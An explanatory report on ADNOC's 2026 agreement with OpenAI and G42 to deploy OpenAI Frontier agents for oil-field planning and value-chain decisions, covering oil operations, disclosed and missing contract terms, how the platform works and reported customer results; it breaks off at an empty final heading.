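# ADNOC's deployment of OpenAI Frontier in its oil and gas operations

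## ADNOC, G42, OpenAI and how an oil company makes decisions

The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) is the state oil company of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 2 November 2026 it signed a multiyear agreement with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build, connect and manage AI agents. It will first use the platform to plan how to develop oil and gas fields. After that, it wants to link decisions that oil companies usually leave to separate departments: how much to produce, what to refine, how to ship it and whom to sell it to.

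### The three parties

The Emirate of Abu Dhabi owns all of ADNOC, according to an announcement ADNOC made to investors about its bonds. The president of the UAE chairs the board, which approved $150 billion of capital spending for 2026 to 2030 at its annual meeting in November 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (2025). Oil and gas made up 39% of Abu Dhabi's economy in 2024, according to *H1* (2026), the half-year results of ADNOC Murban, a subsidiary that borrows on the group's behalf.

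In its review of 2025, ADNOC put its capacity at 4.85 million barrels of crude oil a day, with a target of 5 million by 2027. On its website, it puts its gas capacity at 11.5 billion cubic feet a day. Capacity is what the wells and plants could deliver; actual output is lower and less certain. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), a Reuters story, gives two estimates of crude output in September 2026 for the whole UAE, nearly all of which comes from ADNOC and its partners. OPEC, the oil exporters' group that the UAE left in May, put output at 3.9 million barrels a day, and the International Energy Agency expected 4.4 million. ADNOC told Reuters that the data were wrong but gave no other figures. If either estimate is close, ADNOC had between 450,000 and 930,000 barrels a day of unused capacity, so it had a real choice about how much to pump each day.

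According to the World Economic Forum's *Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC)* listing, ADNOC's businesses run from exploration and production through storage, refining and trading to petrochemicals. ADNOC is more a group of companies than a single firm. Six of its companies are publicly listed, including a driller, a gas processor and a shipping line, and a separate arm, XRG, holds its investments abroad. *Adnoc’s pivot from NOC to investor-facing conglomerate* (Halabi, 2025) describes the change from a "bloated bureaucratic state-run oil firm" as unusually fast for a national oil company in the Gulf. The change matters here because each listed company has outside shareholders, whose interests do not always match the group's.

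G42 builds data centres and sells computing power and AI software. Three company names around it come up repeatedly:

- Inception42 is a subsidiary of G42. On the same day as the ADNOC signing it made its own five-year agreement with OpenAI, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, reported.
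- Presight is G42's data-analytics company, with shares on the Abu Dhabi exchange.
- AIQ builds AI for the energy industry. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025) describes it as a joint venture of ADNOC and G42; G42's side of it sits with Presight.

The Indian wire story *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (Webindia123, 2026) calls G42 a subsidiary of Inception42, when G42 is the parent.

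ADNOC is a customer and part-owner of AIQ. G42, ADNOC's partner in AIQ, also supplies it with computing under the new agreement. OpenAI's models were already among the components of ENERGYai, the agent system that AIQ began building for ADNOC before the Frontier agreement, according to JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers.

OpenAI sells companies the use of its language models, the GPT series. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Given forty years of drilling reports from one field, it could list the wells where the crew lost drilling fluid into cracks in the rock. Companies can buy ChatGPT accounts for their staff, or connect their own software to the models and pay according to use. Since February 2026 they can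 also buy Frontier, which Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, describes as a platform for building and managing agents.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, uses software tools and acts on the results to complete a task. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether to move a planned well 300 metres to the north. A language model alone can discuss the considerations, but an agent could also fetch the rock data for both spots, run a simulation of each, restart a run that crashes, and write up the comparison. Every step takes inference, which means running a trained model. ADNOC's inference will run on computers inside the UAE ("in-country inference"), so a question about a well in Abu Dhabi need not be sent to a data centre in another country.

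### One barrel, from reservoir to buyer

The example here is a barrel of Murban, the light crude from ADNOC's onshore fields. The ADNOC companies named along its route do the physical work. The split of decisions between engineers, planners and traders is typical of large oil companies, and ADNOC's may differ in detail.

**The field plan.** The barrel starts in a reservoir, a body of rock that holds oil or gas in tiny pores. A field is an area that a company develops as one unit, and it may have several reservoirs on top of each other. The Bab field in Abu Dhabi, for instance, has a stack of limestone reservoirs, and a well drilled to a deep one passes through the shallower ones. Geologists build a three-dimensional model of the rock from seismic surveys (echoes of sound waves sent into the ground) and measurements in existing wells. Reservoir engineers then simulate how oil, gas and water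 would flow over several decades under different plans, facilities engineers work out which pipelines and plants each plan needs, and economists estimate what it would cost and earn. Senior managers choose a plan, usually with the agreement of any foreign partners, and the board sets the budget.

A separate company, ADNOC Drilling, drills the well. It had 142 rigs by 2025. Its parent, ADNOC, sets the production target. "We're ready to deliver any production capacity that ADNOC needs," the drilling company's finance chief said in Zawya's *ADNOC Drilling ready to expand UAE oil capacity past 5mln bpd target*. Drilling engineers choose the path of the well, the steel pipe that lines it and the fluid that controls the pressure, and schedulers decide where each rig goes next. These choices can disrupt the field plan. If a rig arrives four months late, it delays the oil from that well, and a new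 processing plant may have to wait longer for enough oil to run.

**Daily production.** Once the well flows, production engineers decide how far to open its choke, the valve that limits the flow. They also decide which wells to close for repairs and where to pump water or gas back underground to maintain pressure. Opening every choke fully is rarely wise, because water may break through to the well early and leave oil stranded behind it. The government also influences output. OPEC quotas capped the UAE's production until 1 May 2026. MarineLink notes that, by OPEC's figures, the country pumped 470,000 barrels a day more in September than its May quota would have allowed.

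Operators in a control room carry out the engineers' choices through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. One such controller automatically closes a well when the pressure in its pipeline passes a set limit. Mistakes in operational technology can be more dangerous than mistakes in office software, because a wrong command to a valve can cause a leak or an explosion rather than just a financial loss.

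**Processing.** Wells bring up a mixture of oil, gas and water, which a separation plant splits at temperatures and pressures set by its operators. The gas goes to ADNOC Gas, which supplies 60% of the UAE's natural gas needs and whose Habshan complex is among the largest gas processing sites in the world, mohamedbinzayed.ae reports. A decision at one company can force a decision at another. Oil wells unavoidably produce gas too, so if ADNOC Gas shuts a processing unit for maintenance, the oil side may have to slow its wells, put the gas back underground or burn it off.

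ADNOC Onshore runs the onshore fields and moves their crude to a delivery point at Jebel Dhanna, on the Gulf coast, or Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, where it meters and values the crude. According to ADNOC Murban, ADNOC is entitled to 60% of the crude from the onshore concessions and foreign oil companies to 40%. ADNOC therefore does not choose the customers for the foreign companies' share.

**Refining.** So far the barrel has been upstream, the industry's word for finding and producing oil and gas. Downstream covers refining, shipping and selling them, including decisions such as how much jet fuel to make at ADNOC's refinery in Ruwais. Refinery planners choose which crudes to run and which products to make, typically a month or so ahead. They use linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the most profitable mix within fixed limits such as the size of each processing unit, the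 sulphur allowed in diesel and the crude that will arrive. If export prices for Murban are high enough, the most profitable plan may leave our barrel out of the refinery.

**Shipping.** If ADNOC exports the barrel, schedulers have to match it with storage space, a loading slot and a tanker. This is routine in most years, but in 2026 war with Iran made it one of the hardest decisions in the chain. Most shipowners would not send vessels through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, so exporters used pipelines that bypass it and tankers that shuttled oil out to other tankers waiting off Fujairah and Oman. Each shuttled cargo ties up two tankers instead of one, and the transfer can take more than a week, as Kate Dourian explains in *Beyond Production* (2026), an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute. Freight and insurance on Middle Eastern crude bound for East Asia rose from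 about 5% of the total cost of the oil before the war to about 30% by the end of October. ADNOC's pipeline from Habshan to Fujairah can carry 1.5 million barrels a day, according to the trade magazine OGN, which is less than a third of the company's production capacity.

**Sale.** ADNOC sells Murban at an official selling price that it announces each month. Some goes to ADNOC's own customers and some to ADNOC Trading, which resells it and tries to earn a margin by choosing when and where to sell it and how to blend it. On paper, much of ADNOC's share first passes through its borrowing subsidiary, ADNOC Murban, which has a right to at least a million barrels a day. In the first half of 2026, ADNOC Murban billed ADNOC for $11.7 billion of crude and ADNOC Trading for $2.7 billion, about a fifth of the total.

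### Why separate teams make these decisions

Nobody set out to keep the people in this chain apart. Their problems differ so much that each group ended up with its own specialists and its own software. A typical large oil company looks roughly like this:

| Decision | How far ahead it looks | Usual software |
|---|---|---|
| Field plan | 20 to 50 years | Geological models, reservoir simulators |
| Drilling | Weeks to two years | Well-design programs, rig schedules |
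| Daily production | Hours to months | Models of flow in wells and pipes, production databases |
| Processing | Seconds to weeks | Control systems, process simulators |
| Refining | Weeks to a few months | Linear-programming models |
| Shipping | Days to three months | Cargo and tank schedules |
| Sale | Minutes to a year | Trading and risk systems |

A reservoir simulator can take hours to compute one possible future for a field, but a trader needs a price in seconds. The simulator divides the rock into many small blocks, the trading system records contracts with customers in places like Japan, and neither holds the other's data. Even the word "barrel" can refer either to oil under pressure in the ground, with gas still dissolved in it, or to crude at the loading terminal, which takes up less room because the gas has come out.

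So the teams pass each other summaries. The planning department gives the reservoir engineers an oil price to assume for the next thirty years, and the engineers supply a production forecast, which the refinery planners treat as fixed. This keeps each problem small enough to solve, but it also throws information away.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. ADNOC has a rig free to drill one new well. Oil from an offshore well would cost $6 a barrel to produce, but tankers would have to load it inside the Gulf. Oil from an onshore well would cost $8 a barrel and go by pipeline to Fujairah. A drilling team that compares production costs picks the offshore well, and in peacetime it may well be right. But if shipping through the strait adds $4 a barrel in tanker and insurance costs, the offshore oil costs $10 a barrel, $2 more than the onshore oil. The shipping team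 knows about the extra $4, but may not hear about the well until someone asks it to find a tanker for the oil.

Oil companies have known about this for a long time. They hold monthly planning meetings across departments, and their engineers have software that couples models of the reservoir, the wells and the surface plant. Joining the whole chain in one model has proved much harder, because it would have to cover both the next fifty years and the next few days. An agent could instead, at least in principle, leave the specialist programs where they are, run each in turn and carry the results from one to the next. ADNOC's press release, which B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026) relays from the news agency AFP, describes connected AI tools that weigh the consequences of operating decisions across production, processing, refining, logistics, sales and trading.

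Some of these barriers exist for good reason, though. Foreign partners who own 40% of the onshore crude may compete with ADNOC for the same buyers, so ADNOC has cause to keep its trading plans out of the systems it shares with them. Outside shareholders in ADNOC Gas could fairly object to a plan that raised the group's profit at their company's expense. Companies also separate operational technology from office networks so that an intruder who gets into somebody's email cannot open a valve. An AI agent with access to every system would bypass all three safeguards, so ADNOC will have to decide, system by system, what its agents may read and what they may change.

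## What the companies announced and what they left out

ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 signed the agreement at ADIPEC, the energy industry's annual conference in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the signing after meeting with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The press reports of 2 and 3 November are based on the parties' statements about the contract, not on the contract itself.

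Many of those reports also seem to share a source. The UAE's state news agency, WAM, wrote the account in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). Three other outlets describe OpenAI's product in almost the same words, as a platform for connecting AI agents and coordinating their work: MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026), TradeArabia's *ADNOC partners with OpenAI, G42 to advance AI across energy operations* (2026) and Sky News Arabia's *أدنوك توقّع اتفاقية شراكة نوعية مع أوبن إيه آي وجي42* (2026). They probably took the wording from ADNOC's press release, in which case all five outlets are repeating one company's promise.

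The promises about field planning come from ADNOC, and OpenAI was less specific. In the statement Gulf News carried, Altman praised Abu Dhabi and the UAE for setting "a bold, global standard for AI integration" but did not mention oil.

Abu Dhabi organisations made three other agreements with OpenAI that day. The emirate's government and OpenAI are converting a set of regulations into machine-readable form so that AI can help officials check permit and certificate applications. The Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority is already using a pilot for food imports, which runs on computers in the UAE. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, agreed with OpenAI and Inception42 to use AI to find investments and assess their risks. Under the five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, OpenAI's engineers will work with Inception42's consultants on projects for large UAE organisations.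 Inception42 also represented G42 in the ADNOC agreement.

### Signed, planned or possible

EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026), which summarizes a second Gulf News report, gives the fullest description of what ADNOC wants to build. The Yeshiva World's *AI PARTNERSHIP* (2026) is shorter, but it reports that ADNOC described the two main applications as "intended capabilities". The table separates what the companies have committed to from what they hope for.

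| Matter | What the companies stated | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier | ADNOC will use the platform under a multiyear agreement | Signed, no start date | Stanciuc |
| In-country inference | GPT models will run on computers in the UAE that G42 provides | Part of the agreement, no start date | Gulf News, Stanciuc |
| Field master planning | Agents will help to prepare development plans | Planned, as the first application | EconoTimes |
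| Plans in hours instead of months | The system could do this | Said to be possible | Stanciuc |
| Valuing oil before production | Agents will link forecasts of the market to operating decisions | Planned, as the second application | EconoTimes |
| Cyber security | ADNOC and OpenAI will work together under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme | Part of the agreement, no details | Stanciuc |
| Staff training | ADNOC employees will receive training | Part of the agreement, no numbers | Stanciuc |
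| Human oversight | Experts will oversee "consequential decisions" | Promised, not defined | Webindia123 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | More than 40,000 ADNOC employees have it | Already introduced | EconoTimes |

Only the last row describes something ADNOC already has. ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to companies, and staff can use it to summarise a report or draft an email. The rollout shows that ADNOC can distribute an OpenAI product on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about whether agents can plan oil fields. Those agents need access to simulators and well records, and they have to get many steps right in sequence.

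For field master planning, ADNOC wants to use decades of records on stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. The system would assess a field's geology, infrastructure and economics together. For example, if a draft plan sent the output of forty new wells to an existing gas plant that would be full by the sixth year, an agent could delay ten of the wells or add the cost of a bigger plant, and rerun the calculation for each option. Separate teams might notice the problem much later.

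The second application concerns oil that is still underground. Agents would continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins, and estimate how each decision would affect the rest of the chain. If they forecast a glut of light crude next spring, for example, they might suggest holding back some Murban wells until the summer. Stanciuc describes the agents as helping the company make decisions, which suggests they would advise ADNOC's staff. It is unclear from this whether an agent could also change a production schedule by itself.

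### "Hours instead of months"

Drawing up a full plan for a field now takes months. By Stanciuc's account, ADNOC has said that the system could cut this to hours. EconoTimes reports that ADNOC expects this, a slightly stronger claim. Neither report describes a test in which the system planned a field, so the claim is best read as a goal until ADNOC publishes such a test.

The goal is also vague, because ADNOC gave no figures for "hours" or "months". A fall from three months to forty hours would meet it, as would a fall from eleven months to five hours.

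A bigger uncertainty is which part of the work ADNOC is timing. In a hypothetical project, engineers might spend two months finding and correcting old well records, then four months building models and comparing plans. Managers and foreign partners might take another four months to review the result. If agents cut the modelling and comparison to a day and nothing else changed, the whole process would shrink from ten months to about six. ADNOC could then truthfully say that its agents draw up a plan in hours, even though an approved plan would still take about six months. The wording in EconoTimes covers the preparation of plans, so it probably leaves out the review.

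Sultan Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive and the UAE's minister of industry, played down speed and said the next step for AI was "making possible what was previously beyond reach". In field planning, that might mean comparing far more alternatives. A team that needs months for each plan can work out only a few in detail, but if each took hours, it could test a hundred, or start again when the cost of tankers doubles. This would help only if the plans were good enough to compare, and ADNOC's claim is about how long a plan takes rather than its quality.

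### Frontier the product, or frontier technology?

ADNOC has not been consistent about what it is buying. In the post on X that Webindia123 quotes, it called itself the first energy company to deploy "OpenAI frontier technology". WAM's text also has "frontier technology", with a small f. People in the AI industry use "frontier" for the most capable current models, so a reader could take ADNOC to mean only that it will use OpenAI's best models.

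If ADNOC used only OpenAI's models, it or a contractor would have to write the software that connects agents to company systems, limits what each agent may do and records what it did. ADNOC would get at least part of that software from OpenAI if it bought the Frontier platform.

The evidence points clearly to the platform. Stanciuc identifies OpenAI Frontier as the product that OpenAI launched in February. TradeArabia refers to "OpenAI's Frontier platform", and ADNOC itself switched to "the platform" later in its post. Translation may have added to the confusion, since the summary on Sky News Arabia replaces "Frontier" with the Arabic for "advanced". But it still describes a platform that connects agents and coordinates their work, which fits the product and would be an odd description of a language model.

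### Oversight of "consequential decisions"

ADNOC wrote on X that its experts "will retain oversight of consequential decisions". The news agency behind the story on Webindia123 paraphrased this as ADNOC's personnel keeping operational authority, which is a stronger promise than ADNOC made. An engineer has authority if she must approve every change before it happens, but a manager can have oversight just by reading a list of the agents' changes at the end of the week, when they may have been in force for days.

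"Consequential" is just as vague. On the day of the signing, TradeArabia listed news that ADNOC had taken a final investment decision on the Ruwais Diyab gas development. Such a decision commits a company to paying for a project, so it would surely count as consequential. Opening the choke on one well by 2% probably would not, but if an agent did that to 500 wells in a week, the combined effect on the reservoir could be large, even though no single change looked important enough for an expert to check.

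Under the Abu Dhabi government's own agreement with OpenAI, officials keep "oversight and accountability for final decisions" and can trace each of the AI's assessments to the regulation behind it, according to Gulf News. The article's passage on ADNOC contains neither promise. Tracing is easier for food imports, where a written rule determines whether a shipment is allowed, than for a field plan, which rests on thousands of estimates about rock that nobody has seen. ADNOC could still require its agents to record which data and simulator runs led to each recommendation, so that an engineer could repeat the runs.

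### What the companies did not disclose

Stanciuc reports that the companies have not disclosed the agreement's value or the rollout date. ADNOC's post, WAM's text and the reports by Stanciuc and EconoTimes omit several other terms.

- Price: without it, nobody outside can judge whether the system earns more than it costs. Abu Dhabi companies do sometimes publish such figures. AIQ valued its three-year agreement with ADNOC, for ENERGYai and other tools, at $340 million. It would also help to know whether ADNOC pays a fixed fee or pays for use, because under the second arrangement every extra plan that the agents try adds to the bill.
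- Length: "multiyear" could mean two years or ten. Field plans look decades ahead and new wells can take years to drill and connect. A short contract might therefore end before anyone could compare the agents' production forecasts with what the wells delivered.
- Rollout date: the signing started no public clock. If no agent is planning a field by the end of 2027, ADNOC will not have missed any date that it announced.
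- Fields: a small field with good records would be a much easier start than a giant one with several reservoirs and sixty years of paper files. Ownership matters too. Where foreign companies hold a share, they may want a say in whether an AI system plans the field.
- Models: "GPT models" covers a range of products that differ in ability and price, and OpenAI regularly replaces them. An agent might recommend one plan with this year's model and another with next year's, from the same data. ADNOC would need to know who decides when to switch, and who repeats the tests afterwards.
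- Performance targets: ADNOC has given no figure for the extra oil, the lower costs or the error rate that would make the project a success. A useful test would be to let agents and engineers plan the same field separately, then have a third group judge both plans without knowing which was which.

Liability may be the hardest of the missing terms, because three companies would contribute to each result. Say an agent misreads the units in an old well report, and ADNOC builds a $60 million processing unit that turns out to be too small. The mistake might lie in OpenAI's model, in the software that connected it to the records, or in the record itself, and an ADNOC engineer may have approved the plan. Software suppliers usually cap their liability for such losses, often at about one year of the customer's fees. If this contract has a similar cap, ADNOC would bear most of the cost of a serious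 planning error, so it would have good reason to pay for careful checks by its own staff.

The companies have also not said who may use ADNOC's data, or for what. Stanciuc reports that they will combine OpenAI's models with ADNOC's industrial data, which could be done in two ways. An agent can look up a well record when it needs one, which leaves the model unchanged. Or engineers can fine-tune the model, training it further on ADNOC's records so that it retains some of the information in them. ADNOC would then want to control who can use the fine-tuned model, since it might help a competitor understand Abu Dhabi's reservoirs.

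In-country inference resolves only part of this, because it does not determine where the companies store the questions and answers afterwards, which OpenAI or G42 employees can read them, or whether OpenAI may train later models on them. A contract can settle each point in a sentence or two, and this one may well do so. But a foreign company that owns part of a field and has helped pay for its surveys and wells would want to see those terms before ADNOC connected the field's records to an agent.

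## How OpenAI Frontier works and what its customers report

OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February 2026, nine months before ADNOC's agreement. It sits between a company's existing software and the AI agents that use it, and gives managers one place to connect agents, set limits on them and check their work. Nearly all public information about it comes from OpenAI, including the launch post, *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), which gives few technical details. *Management for Agents*, an article on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI "revealed little information about the system".

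At first, Frontier was more a service than a program that customers could buy and install. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February that it was not yet a generally available packaged product, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*. It bundled ChatGPT Enterprise with OpenAI's existing tools for building agents, and OpenAI's engineers would fit them to each customer's systems. OpenAI told VentureBeat that Frontier would not replace those tools, so ADNOC could probably have built agents on OpenAI's models without it. Frontier mainly adds a way to manage many agents. OpenAI's product page shows no price, which suggests that each customer negotiates its own.

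### The parts of the platform

OpenAI calls the first part "business context". It links Frontier to a company's information sources, such as data warehouses (central stores of records from many systems), customer databases and internal applications. It also gives every agent the same account of what the records mean. That could be the harder job in an oil company, where one database may list a well as BB-114 and another by its permit number, and "rate" may mean barrels a day in one table and cubic metres an hour in the next. If each agent had to interpret the records on its own, two agents could give an engineer different totals for the same field.

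Agents also need a way to operate other programs. The only specific standard TechTarget could report at launch was the Model Context Protocol, an open set of rules for linking agents to tools and data. To use it, a developer writes a small connector that gives the agent a list of commands. A connector for a reservoir simulator might let the agent load a field model, change the limit on gas production, and retrieve the monthly oil output. The agent can then run the simulator without using its menus, but cannot use any function the developer left off the list.

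Some older engineering programs have no good way to take commands from other software. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may help with these. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that it can use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, so developers need not build a connection for every program. This could save a lot of work for a program that engineers open only twice a year. ADNOC has not said whether it will use Astra this way.

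In the second part, "agent execution", agents open files, run code and use tools, with several working in parallel. OpenAI says the agents also build "memories" from past work. For example, if an engineer tells an agent that a compressor loses a tenth of its capacity in the August heat, the agent could apply that to the next plan. Someone would have to delete that memory once ADNOC replaced the compressor.

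Agents can run on a customer's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's computers. The Frontier application itself had fewer hosting options in early 2026. Customers who bought it from OpenAI got a version hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, VentureBeat reported. The alternative was Amazon Web Services, which OpenAI (2026) named as the only outside cloud company that would distribute Frontier. ADNOC plans to run the models on computers from G42, which matches neither arrangement. It is unclear whether those computers will also hold the Frontier application and its logs.

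OpenAI says that Frontier has built-in ways to evaluate agents and improve their work. *Management for Agents* infers from OpenAI's promotional images that a company can compare an agent's answers with known correct ones, or have a language model grade them on qualities such as politeness. Field planning has few known answers because a plan's results take decades to appear. ADNOC could partly get around this by giving an agent only what engineers knew about a field in 2010, asking it to forecast production to 2025, and comparing the forecast with actual production. I would be warier of using a language model as the grader, since it might give a well-written plan high marks even if the plan chose the wrong wells.

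Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's login, and administrators decide what the agent can open or change. Frontier also logs what agents do. OpenAI says the platform aligns with several security standards, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. These standards cover how a supplier protects data and don't assess whether an agent's answers are right.

A separate identity matters because an agent would otherwise use a person's access. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a related product in ChatGPT, describes agents that can reach an application through the user's connection. Suppose an ADNOC planner can see both trading plans and the field data that ADNOC shares with its foreign partners. An agent with all of her access could copy a trading price into a report for the partners. Limiting the agent to the field data would prevent this.

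### OpenAI's engineers at the customer's site

OpenAI sends "forward deployed engineers" to work inside a customer's organisation. Many of them now belong to the OpenAI Deployment Company, a subsidiary that OpenAI launched in May 2026 with more than $4 billion in initial investment. Its first acquisition, the consulting firm Tomoro, was to bring about 150 engineers and specialists. A second, Northslope, would expand the group to hundreds of people, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI also has its own team, which it keeps fairly small and focused on lessons for its products and research, according to an interview by the newsletter Engineering Leadership.

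In a typical job, according to OpenAI's announcement of the subsidiary (OpenAI, 2026), the engineers first look for the places where AI could be worth most, then choose a few tasks with the customer's managers and operating teams. They then design, build, test and install the agents, and connect them to the company's data, tools and controls. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* job advertisement lists measures of success that include regular use of the system by the customer and a measurable effect on the work.

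The February spokesperson expected much of this work to be "bespoke". At ADNOC, an OpenAI engineer building a connector may never have seen a reservoir model and would need help from a reservoir engineer who has never built a connector. They would have to agree on details such as whether a simulator run that stops in year 19 has failed or shows that the field has run out of profitable oil.

### One question, step by step

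ADNOC has not published its design, so this example uses invented numbers. A field produces 100,000 barrels of oil and 80 million cubic feet of gas a day. An engineer asks what happens to the field's plan if a gas plant closes for a month.

1. Frontier applies the agent's permissions. The agent may read the field plan, the well data and the maintenance schedule, and may run the simulator on a copy of the field model. It cannot change the official plan or send commands to the control room.
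2. Using the business context, the agent finds that all of the field's gas goes to the plant that is closing. Another plant has room for 30 million cubic feet a day, and compressors at the field can put 20 million back underground. The remaining 30 million has nowhere to go.
3. The agent works out two ways to produce less gas. Slowing every well equally would cost 37,500 barrels of oil a day. Closing only the gassiest wells, which bring up 2,000 cubic feet with each barrel, would cost 15,000.
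4. Through a connector, the agent runs both options in the reservoir simulator. The runs estimate how much of the lost oil the field could produce later, and whether two new wells due that month should wait.
5. Frontier applies a test that engineers wrote earlier: does the gas leaving the wells equal the gas that the plant and the compressors can take? It does.
6. The agent recommends closing the gassiest wells, which would delay 450,000 barrels over 30 days instead of about 1.1 million. The log records the data and the simulator runs behind the answer.

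The engineer then notices a mistake. The compressors get their electricity from the plant that is closing, so they would stop too, and another 20 million cubic feet of gas a day would have to be handled. This raises the loss from the gassiest wells from 15,000 to 25,000 barrels a day. The test missed the problem because the gas balanced on paper, and the power supply was shown in an electrical drawing that nobody had connected to the platform.

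She corrects the answer and adds a check of the power supply to the test. In a real deployment, much of the early work would probably look like this, as engineers discover which facts exist only in old drawings or a colleague's memory.

### What customers report

OpenAI's launch post begins with results that it describes as examples from the past few years, and introduces Frontier only afterwards. The table below lists these results alongside later accounts from OpenAI of the network equipment maker Cisco (OpenAI, 2026) and the computer maker HP (OpenAI), and a TechInformed article on the insurer State Farm. Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software.

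| Customer | What it reportedly achieved or plans | OpenAI product |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed energy producer | Up to 5% more output, worth over $1 billion in revenue | Agents, before Frontier |
| Unnamed manufacturer | Production optimisation in one day instead of six weeks | Agents, before Frontier |
| Unnamed investment company | Over 90% more time for salespeople to spend with customers | Agents, before Frontier |
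| Unnamed hardware developer | Cause of a failed test found in minutes instead of about four hours | Agents, platform not stated |
| Cisco | Defects resolved at 10 to 15 times the previous rate; over 1,500 engineering hours saved a month | Codex and direct access to models |
| HP | Will oversee its agents in one place as it moves beyond pilots | Frontier |
| State Farm | Early-stage plans to support its staff and insurance agents | Frontier |

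None of these numbers can clearly be attributed to Frontier, although Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) credited the platform with the investment company's gain. It also mentioned a technology customer that saved 1,500 hours a month, the figure OpenAI later published for Cisco. If that customer was Cisco, the saving came from a coding tool.

The energy producer's result is the closest to what ADNOC wants. It does not appear to have involved Frontier either, since the spokesperson told TechTarget that OpenAI hoped to match such outcomes with its first six Frontier customers. OpenAI did not say whether the producer sells oil, gas or electricity, or how long it took to earn the extra $1 billion. If it sells oil at $70 a barrel, $1 billion a year is about 39,000 barrels a day. If that is 5% of its output, it produces around 780,000 barrels a day, and could be a large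 oil company or one division of a much larger one. Because "up to 5%" is a maximum, the average gain may have been much smaller.

A producer's output can also rise because it drilled new wells or had fewer breakdowns. The producer could have isolated the agents' effect by using them on a random half of its wells and running the rest as before. If output rose by 5% in the first group and 4% in the second, the agents would account for about one percentage point of the increase. OpenAI doesn't mention such a comparison group in its post.

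Cisco's saving of 1,500 hours a month is hard to judge without knowing how many engineers share it. It would be modest for 1,000 engineers, at an hour and a half each, but enormous for a team of 20. The hardware developer's case is better evidence because OpenAI gives the time before and after. It is also fairly close to field planning, since the agents combine simulation logs, documents and code. But the agents identify the "most likely" cause of each failure, and OpenAI does not say how often they are right. If the answer they give in three minutes is wrong, an engineer may still need the original four hours to find the cause.

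OpenAI published these cases to sell its products, and it names no outside body that checked the figures. It would be unlikely to include a customer whose agents failed. OpenAI's broader research also does not establish whether customers earn more. Fortune (2026) found a table in an OpenAI report that showed no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff used AI, but the revenue figures predate those employees' use of ChatGPT, so they cannot show how AI affected revenue.

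### Is ADNOC the first energy company?

ADNOC says it is the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, which is a narrower claim than being the first to use OpenAI's models or AI agents.

Three other energy companies might seem to contradict it:

- The unnamed producer in the launch post used agents earlier, but apparently without Frontier.
- SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centre campuses, agreed in January 2026 to become a major OpenAI customer, according to OpenAI (2026). It planned to use ChatGPT and OpenAI's models, and the announcement came a month before Frontier's launch.
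- OpenAI's Frontier product page describes an energy customer that predicts the effects of natural disasters to avoid millions in losses. This is the most awkward case for ADNOC, because the example appears on the page that advertises Frontier. But OpenAI neither names the customer nor says that it used the platform.

None of the early customers OpenAI named is an energy company, so none contradicts the claim. The first six were HP, State Farm, the software companies Intuit and Oracle, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, and Uber. OpenAI also said that "dozens" of existing customers had piloted Frontier's approach, but named only the bank BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile. The unnamed pilot customers could include an energy company.

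The claim is therefore plausible, but only OpenAI can confirm it. A safer wording would be "first energy company to announce that it will use Frontier". MEED wrote that the partnership makes ADNOC the first to "deploy" the platform, but there is no rollout date, so another energy company could have agents working on Frontier sooner.

### Agents at other oil companies

By late 2025, one in five energy companies already used AI agents of some kind, according to a report by ADNOC and Microsoft covered by The National (2025). The report drew on more than 850 experts, but both sponsors had an interest in showing that adoption was growing. "Using" agents could also mean anything from one trial in the accounts department to a system that schedules a whole drilling fleet.

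ADNOC's large competitors have taken different approaches to AI. Saudi Aramco announced its own language model in 2024, with 250 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Having its own model gives Aramco more control, but the company has to pay to keep it competitive with those of the leading AI companies. BP's approach is closer to ADNOC's. In 2024 it extended its long partnership with Palantir, an American data company, to add language models to software that already represented its oil and gas operations. Shell has used software from the American company C3 AI to predict equipment failures, and Equinor uses AI to suggest and compare well paths. Those last two uses do not require an agent, because a program can, for example, forecast a pump failure from the pump's vibration without planning a series of steps.

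These projects may offer ADNOC lessons about data and staff, but not a Frontier system that it could copy.

### What going first involves

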